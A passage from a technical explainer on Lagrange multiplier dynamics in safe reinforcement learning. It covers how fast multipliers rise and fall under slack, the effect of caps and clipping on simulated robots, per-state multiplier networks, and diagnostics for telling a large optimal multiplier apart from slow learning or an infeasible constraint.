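SafePO's standard runs last 10 million steps, which is 500 updates if an epoch has 20,000 steps. With Adam and these settings, λ would barely exceed 17.5 even if the robot broke the limit in every epoch. Its growth under Adam also doesn't reflect how bad the violations were, since a steady cost of 26 raises λ as fast as a steady cost of 50. Anyone comparing multipliers between papers therefore needs to know the optimizer. Spoor and colleagues use the same initial value and learning rate as SafePO, but their list of settings does not include an optimizer for the multiplier.

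### Slack limits how fast it falls

No policy has an expected cost below d − ζ, so apart from sampling noise, a plain gradient update lowers λ by at most the learning rate times the slack ζ. With a learning rate of 0.035 and a slack of 5, λ falls by at most 0.175 per update. Falling from 50 to zero therefore takes at least 286 updates, compared with 58 for the climb. Those 286 updates take 5.7 million steps, over half of a standard run.

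| Slack ζ | Largest fall per update | Updates to fall from 50 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.875 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 286 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 1,429 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

The first row is the best case, because costs can't be negative and so the slack can't exceed the limit. In practice λ falls more slowly than in the table, because the policy starts to use up its margin to earn reward as λ falls. However, λ only has to fall to λ*, not to zero.

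The drift argument relies on the same downward pull, but it also requires the policy to respond quickly enough to the current λ. PPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee this, so violations that occur while the policy is still adjusting can push λ far above H/ζ. The slack determines only how quickly λ can fall back afterward.

Adam slows the descent further relative to the climb. With PyTorch's default settings, its estimate of the typical gradient size reflects roughly the last thousand updates. After 500 updates with a violation of 25, a surplus of 5 is small relative to that estimate, so λ at first falls by only about 0.007 per update. It would take roughly 1,400 updates to fall from 17.5 to zero.

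### What dividing by 1 + λ does

OmniSafe and SafePO divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the two weights sum to one. Stooke and colleagues introduce this rescaling because a large λ would otherwise change the network's parameters too much. For a fixed λ, the rescaling doesn't change which policy is best.

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
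|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At λ = 99 the network is already learning almost entirely from the cost. Raising λ to 999 hardly changes the policy update, so it can't make the network safe much sooner. But λ later has to fall 900 further, which takes at least 5,143 more plain gradient updates with a slack of 5. Without the division, a larger λ would produce larger steps away from danger, but it could also destabilize the network.

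When λ falls from 50 to zero with a slack of 5, the descent takes 286 updates, and the weight on the reward stays below 10% for about 234 of them. A robot that already satisfies its safety constraint may therefore keep avoiding useful work for millions of steps.

### Multipliers recorded in training

Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. To locate λ*, they trained networks with the multiplier fixed at each of 25 values per task and looked for the value at which the final cost crossed the limit. All four crossings lay within the ranges they tested, which had upper ends between 2 and 8, depending on the task. The automatically updated multiplier oscillated noticeably. After the cost first reached the limit, it was above the limit for 44.7% of the remaining steps in the Circle task, 47.3% in Goal, 24.4% in Button and 20.8% in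 Push.

The final policies nonetheless matched the return of the best fixed multiplier in Circle and Goal and exceeded it in Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning. A multiplier that starts near zero lets the network first learn to earn reward and then corrects its behavior, while a multiplier fixed at λ* makes it cautious from the beginning. An early period of violation, with the growth in λ that it causes, can therefore improve the final policy, but this approach is suitable only when violations during training are acceptable.

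Raising the multiplier's learning rate does not necessarily make the multiplier larger. When Stooke and colleagues raised it on a four-legged robot task, the swings in cost shortened, shrank and eventually disappeared because the penalty took effect sooner. At high rates, however, the weight on the cost jumped between its extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding a term that reacts to the current violation damped the swings at moderate rates.

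In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach, updating the multipliers on a slower time scale than the policy so that the network could adapt to one penalty before the next increase. The policy then comes closer to the best response that the theorems assume, but it may violate the constraint for longer while the penalty builds up.

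Multipliers also rise quickly and fall slowly in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies networks that adapt to a task over successive episodes using their record of earlier ones. In the navigation and velocity tasks, the average multiplier peaked within three episodes and then declined slowly. In a simpler grid task, it peaked around the tenth episode. The peaks were 25% to 46% of each environment's upper limit, but they are averages over tasks and three training seeds, so individual multipliers may have gone higher.

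### One multiplier for every state

A robot can meet a limit on average cost and still be dangerous when it starts in a few states. Some designers therefore require it to be safe whichever state s it starts in. This can be written as F(s) ≤ 0, where F(s) is the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow from s. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a second neural network supplies as a function λ(s).

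*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) explains why networks that output a multiplier λ(s) for each state oscillate even more than a single multiplier. The multiplier still lags behind the policy, but now an overshoot in one state spreads to others. Raising λ(s) at an obstacle also raises it at safe places nearby, because the network generalizes between similar states. Once the robot learns to avoid the obstacle, the training data contain fewer visits to it, and the network may lose the high λ(s) still needed there. A gradient step on the network's weights also doesn't change each λ(s) by the amount the theory prescribes.

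Their method computes the desired new value at each state,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and trains the network to match it by ordinary regression. The factor ρ also sets the strength of a quadratic penalty on the current violation, which acts before the multiplier has caught up. The network updates only once every 200 policy steps.

The constraint F(s) ≤ 0, like a limit of zero collisions, leaves no slack at any state, so the target can never be lower than the current λ(s). In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replace zero with a tolerance of 0.1 to prevent overly cautious policies. This creates a slack of at most 0.1. With ρ at 5, the largest value they allow, the target can fall by at most 0.5 per update, but it would rise by about 500 at a state followed only by unsafe steps. The network takes only five small steps towards each target, so its output moves much less than this,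 but the asymmetry between rises and falls remains.

Across eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent increased the oscillation. At high speeds, the older kind of network assigned nearly uniform high multipliers across the arena, while the new one still distinguished obstacles from open ground. A large λ(s) may therefore result from how the network generalizes rather than from danger at s.

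The accompanying convergence proof assumes exact function approximation, a reward concave in the policy, and a constraint convex in the policy. The proof also uses the distance to an optimal multiplier, so such a multiplier must exist. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example of minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0 showed.

A single multiplier may be enough in practice. *EigenSafe* (2025) says that its multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, but uses one number for all of them, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints effectively.

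### Telling three causes apart

A multiplier can rise because λ* is large, because the policy is learning slowly or because no policy can meet the limit. *Towards Constraint-aware Learning for Resource Allocation in NFV Networks* (2024) shows that the multiplier can grow without bound when the constraint is infeasible, because every update adds a violation to it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves the same for individual states. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward then drops out of the objective for starting states from which no policy is safe.

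*Feasible Actor-Critic* uses this result in reverse, classifying a state as infeasible once λ(s) exceeds a chosen threshold. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which trains a driving policy, also treats multipliers above a threshold as infinite. But a multiplier can also exceed a threshold when the constraint is feasible. Suppose a robot's safest possible policy has a cost of 26 and the limit is 25, so the constraint is infeasible. If the robot follows that policy for 500 plain gradient updates, λ reaches only 17.5. If another robot has a feasible constraint and its cost falls steadily from 50 to the limit of 25 over 400 updates, λ reaches 175. Any threshold between 17.5 and 175 would misclassify both constraints.

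A few additional measurements can separate the causes:

| Measurement | Large λ* | Slow policy learning | Infeasible constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on cost alone | Cost falls below the limit | Cost falls below the limit, but only after many epochs | Cost stays above the limit |
| Freeze λ and keep training | Cost settles above the limit until λ is very high | Cost falls below the limit at a moderate λ | Cost settles above the limit at every λ |
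| Double the multiplier's learning rate | λ settles around the same level | λ has a higher peak | λ climbs faster and never settles |

Training on cost alone also shows how much growth is unavoidable. Multiplying the total violation in that run by the learning rate gives roughly the peak multiplier that plain gradient updates would produce even if the network ignored reward from the start. If the observed peak is close to this estimate, a lower λ* would not have prevented it. Proving infeasibility requires a reason why every policy must fail, so a cost that stays above the limit during training is not enough. For example, if each episode starts inside a hazard that takes at least 30 steps to leave, at a cost of 1 per step, no policy can meet a limit of 25.

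Freezing λ works because the best policy violates the constraint when λ is below every optimal multiplier and satisfies it when λ is above them all. Training must then continue long enough for the cost to settle. Spoor and colleagues' full sweep of 25 values, with ten seeds and 10 million steps per run, took 2.5 billion steps for each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested only eight values between 0.3 and 1,000, which is enough to find the order of magnitude.

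A multiplier that settles at a high level may also just reflect the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies λ* by ten. OmniSafe has an option to standardize the reward advantages, which includes dividing them by their standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1 and the cost advantages keep their original scale, a logged multiplier of 50 corresponds to 5 in the original units, and 5 is the value to compare with the slack bound.

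## Caps and clipping of the multiplier in deep safe reinforcement learning

In the theorems, the cap on the multiplier comes from the slack ζ. People who train neural networks rarely know ζ, so they either leave the cap out or choose it by trial and error.

OmniSafe and SafePO, the two libraries discussed above, don't cap the multiplier by default. OmniSafe accepts an optional upper bound, and the example code in SafePO doesn't set one. OmniSafe also has a PID version, whose multiplier depends on the current violation and its trend as well as on past violations. That version has a maximum penalty setting, but the documentation gives no rule for choosing it.

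### A cap that may be infinite

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) projects the multiplier λ onto the interval [0, λ_max]. According to a footnote, λ_max can be infinite if every local minimum of the expected cost satisfies the constraint. As λ grows, the cost increasingly dominates the training objective, so gradient steps move the network towards one of these minima.

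This assumption neither implies Slater's condition nor follows from it. It can hold without any slack, since a minimum that exactly meets the limit is enough. A problem with plenty of slack can still violate it if training can get stuck at an unsafe minimum. The assumption also doesn't guarantee a bounded multiplier. In the earlier example of minimizing x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only minimum of x² is feasible, but no finite multiplier is optimal.

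Tessler and colleagues also trained six simulated robots with fixed multipliers and a limit of 25% on average motor torque. With λ = 0.1, Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded the limit, at 32.8% and 28.5%, while HalfCheetah used only 13.9% but earned a reward of −0.4. With λ = 100, Humanoid still used 30.5%, although the adaptive method found a policy that used 24.3%. Raising a cap on λ would not solve this problem, because training failed to find an available safe policy even with a very large penalty.

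### What a cap of 1 did to six walking robots

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) give the clearest test of different caps. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, finds the best small change to the policy for the current multiplier, then trains the network to imitate the result. They tried caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and infinity on six robots with speed limits, and chose 2 for FOCOPS and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

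The table expresses rewards and costs as fractions of those of an unconstrained agent. The speed limit is 0.50 on this scale.

| Cap | FOCOPS, average reward | FOCOPS, HalfCheetah cost | FOCOPS, Swimmer cost | PPO-Lagrangian, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

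Zhang and colleagues conclude that FOCOPS is largely insensitive to the cap, since removing it lowers performance by only 0.3% on average. This conclusion holds for caps of 2 or more. With a cap of 1, HalfCheetah and Swimmer exceed their speed limits by more than a fifth. The extra speed helps give this cap the highest average reward in the table, so a designer who compared caps by reward alone would choose it.

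The slack bound explains why a multiplier cap of 1 is too low for HalfCheetah. In the standard simulator, the robot's reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and its cost is its speed. Its total reward therefore never exceeds its total cost, so a policy that meets the cost limit d has a total reward of at most d. A robot that stands still has zero reward and zero cost, which gives a slack of d. The sharp bound on λ* is then at most d/d = 1.

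The true λ* is probably close to 1, because raising the speed limit slightly increases the achievable reward by almost the same amount. A cap of 1 therefore leaves almost no room above λ*, and at that cap the penalty for moving faster roughly cancels the reward. The sweep selected a cap of 2, which is twice the bound. FOCOPS standardizes its advantages, which normally changes the multiplier's units, but this should matter little for HalfCheetah because its reward and cost signals are so similar. Swimmer's reward has the same form. The other four robots also earn a bonus for staying upright, which may be why a cap of 1 hardly affected their costs.

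PPO-Lagrangian kept HalfCheetah and Swimmer at their cost limits even with a cap of 1. Its reward was lower with higher caps, and more than half of that loss occurred between a cap of 10 and no cap. Here the cap mainly limited the overshoot described in the previous section. A higher cap was not always safer either. When Zhang and colleagues added a multiplier to TRPO, an older relative of PPO, Swimmer's cost was 0.53 with a cap of 2 and 0.78 with no cap.

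The effect of a low cap also depends on where the multiplier enters the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so a cap of 1 gives the cost at most half the weight. Constrained update projection (CUP) instead takes an ordinary PPO step for reward, followed by a second step that reduces cost. In the OmniSafe code, the second step minimizes

kλ × (cost advantage) + relative entropy,

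averaged over the data, where the relative entropy measures the distance from the policy after the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the usual setting for estimating advantages, k is about 6. An exact second step would multiply an action's probability by exp(−kλA_C), before rescaling. For an action with a cost advantage of 1, this factor is about 0.003 when λ = 1 and 0.94 when λ = 0.01. A cap of 0.01 would therefore make CUP behave almost like plain PPO.

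### Setting the cap by the reward it costs

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, has an explicit rule for choosing the cap. Its multiplier works after training, when the network's weights are fixed. The network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, measured in standard deviations, and the method multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λĉ). After each episode it updates

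λ ← min(U, max(0, λ + U(G − B)/B_max)),

where G is the cost of the episode, B is the cost budget for the current task and B_max is the largest budget in that environment.

To find the cap U, the researchers ran the trained networks on training tasks with fixed multipliers of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. They set U to the largest tested value up to which the average return in the last three episodes stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0. They also looked for the fixed multiplier with the fewest budget violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return.

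| Environment | Budgets | Cap U | Good fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | 1–15 | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 10–50 | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 10–50 | 10 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0–15 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant (running) | 0–15 | 30 | 10 |

In CarGoal no tested value passed the second test, so the table shows the one that came closest.

The rule for U measures how much reward is lost to the penalty. It uses neither the cost of any policy nor the budget, so it can't measure the slack. In Ant, the cap is 30 for a budget of 15, which may leave plenty of slack. It is also 30 for a budget of 0, which leaves no slack and means that no episode can lower λ.

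Suppose two networks both fall below 75% of their original return somewhere between λ = 10 and λ = 30, so both receive a cap of 10. If the first meets its budget at λ = 2 and the second only at λ = 50, the cap is well above what the first needs, but the second will never meet its budget. The rule does limit how useless an overcautious policy can become, which is a sensible aim for a system already in use. On the test tasks, the final return was lower than that of a similar network without a multiplier, by 18% in Ant and by 5% to 7% in three other environments.

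The peaks mentioned in the previous section, at 0.25 to 0.46 of the cap on average, might suggest that the caps were comfortably high. However, the step size is proportional to U. Dividing the update by U gives

λ/U ← min(1, max(0, λ/U + (G − B)/B_max)),

and U no longer appears on its own. If B_max is 15, an episode that exceeds its budget by 3 raises λ by a fifth of the cap, whether the cap is 1 or 1,000. The cap affects the fraction only by changing the agent's behavior and therefore its later costs. A peak at 0.4 of the cap is compatible with a cap that is far too low.

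A larger multiplier did not always make the agent safer. Compared with λ = 0, the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of Ant episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess per episode from 1.56 to 2.23. The method penalizes only the predicted cost of the next step, so an action with a low predicted cost can lead to high-cost actions later.

### How far the useful multiplier varies

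One cap for every task would be reasonable if λ* varied little. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expanded version of their 2025 study, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how much λ* varies across eight tasks. They again estimated it by training networks with 25 fixed multipliers and finding where the cost crosses the limit, this time for two limits per task. The multipliers ranged from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds for each and 35 million steps per run. They used another 480 runs to compare fixing the multiplier at the estimated λ* with two automatic updates, for a total of 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

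| Task | λ* at limit 10 | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

In every task, the estimate falls as the limit loosens, as expected from the exchange-rate argument, but the size of the change varies widely. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raises λ* by a third in Circle and triples it in Push. In Hopper, λ* is 16 times as large at a limit of 25 as at 400, although the value of 0.07 is less certain because it lies below the range of multipliers tested. Across the table, the largest estimate is more than 100 times the smallest.

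A cap of 2 would be below λ* in five of the 16 combinations of task and limit. A single cap would have to be about 16 to be at least twice λ* for every combination, as in the theorems. That is over 200 times the estimate for Hopper at a limit of 400, so it would do little to restrain an overshoot there. A cap that suits a robot at one cost limit may be wrong if the operator changes the limit.

These numbers already benefit from a correction for scale. Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

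β = (length of the reward gradient)/(length of the cost gradient),

so that reward and cost have equal influence when λ = 1. In the original units, the multiplier is λβ. If the slack bound gives 20 and β is 5, the corresponding value in the code is 4. But β changes during training, so a fixed cap on λ is a moving cap on the actual price of a violation. Without the correction, the estimates would probably vary even more, since average returns in the study range from below 1 in Button to over 4,000 in the running tasks.

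The estimates are also imprecise. When Spoor and colleagues trained networks with λ fixed at the estimated λ*, the average final cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 combinations. In others it was far below the limit, such as 4.75 for Circle at a limit of 25. The plain gradient update, for which they list no cap, exceeded the limit in only four combinations, by at most 11%. A designer who uses such a sweep to choose a cap should therefore set it well above the measured crossing point.

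### Testing whether a cap binds

A cap binds when an update would push λ above U and the projection sets it back to U. The simplest test is to look at the recorded multiplier, which the OmniSafe code for PPO-Lagrangian logs at every update. It is best to plot each seed separately, because averages can hide a binding cap. For example, if the cap is 10 and three runs end at 10, 3 and 2, their average is 5, only half the cap.

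A cap that binds briefly early in training may be useful, because it shortens the later descent. The case to investigate is a multiplier that stays at U while the cost remains above the limit. Repeating the run with a cap several times higher, the same seeds and enough time for λ to rise gives one of two results:

- **The cost falls to the limit.** The old cap was too low.
- **The cost stays above the limit.** No policy may be able to meet the limit, or training may be stuck, as with Humanoid at λ = 100.

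In CUP, the limit on policy changes can also restrict safety improvements. The OmniSafe version records how many passes over the data the second step completes before it hits this limit. If the step nearly always stops after one pass, a larger multiplier may make little difference.

A designer who has no record of λ can check whether the cap ever binds by comparing runs with and without it. If it never binds, runs with the same seeds should be identical, apart from small numerical differences between machines. For PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues report the same reward and cost with caps of 3, 5, 10 and infinity, which suggests that λ never passed 3. On HalfCheetah, the reward drops from 0.36 with a cap of 10 to 0.27 with no cap, so λ probably exceeded 10. This comparison does not work for the November 2026 method, because changing the cap also changes the step size.

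Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that a cap can't bind. Spoor and colleagues cap λ at 100 for the PID version, whose main term adds 0.0001 to λ per unit of violation. Their runs have 1,750 epochs, so even a violation of 100 in every epoch would add only 17.5. In the Goal task with a limit of 10, the cap therefore didn't cause this version's excess cost, which averaged 27.5 at the end of training.

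A cap that never binds reveals nothing about how large the slack is. Rearranging the sharp bound gives

ζ ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄))/λ*,

where π̄ is the safest policy. A large λ* therefore limits how large the slack can be, but a small λ* does not guarantee any slack at all. When the warehouse robot's limit is one collision, its slack is zero. Its multiplier still stops rising soon after it passes 4/3, because the long route then scores best and exactly meets the limit. A cap of 10 would never bind.

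The multiplier may also stay below the cap because the run is short. In the previous section's example, the robot's lowest possible cost is 26 and its limit is 25, so no policy can meet the limit. After 500 updates, λ reaches only 17.5, so a cap of 30 would not bind in that run either.
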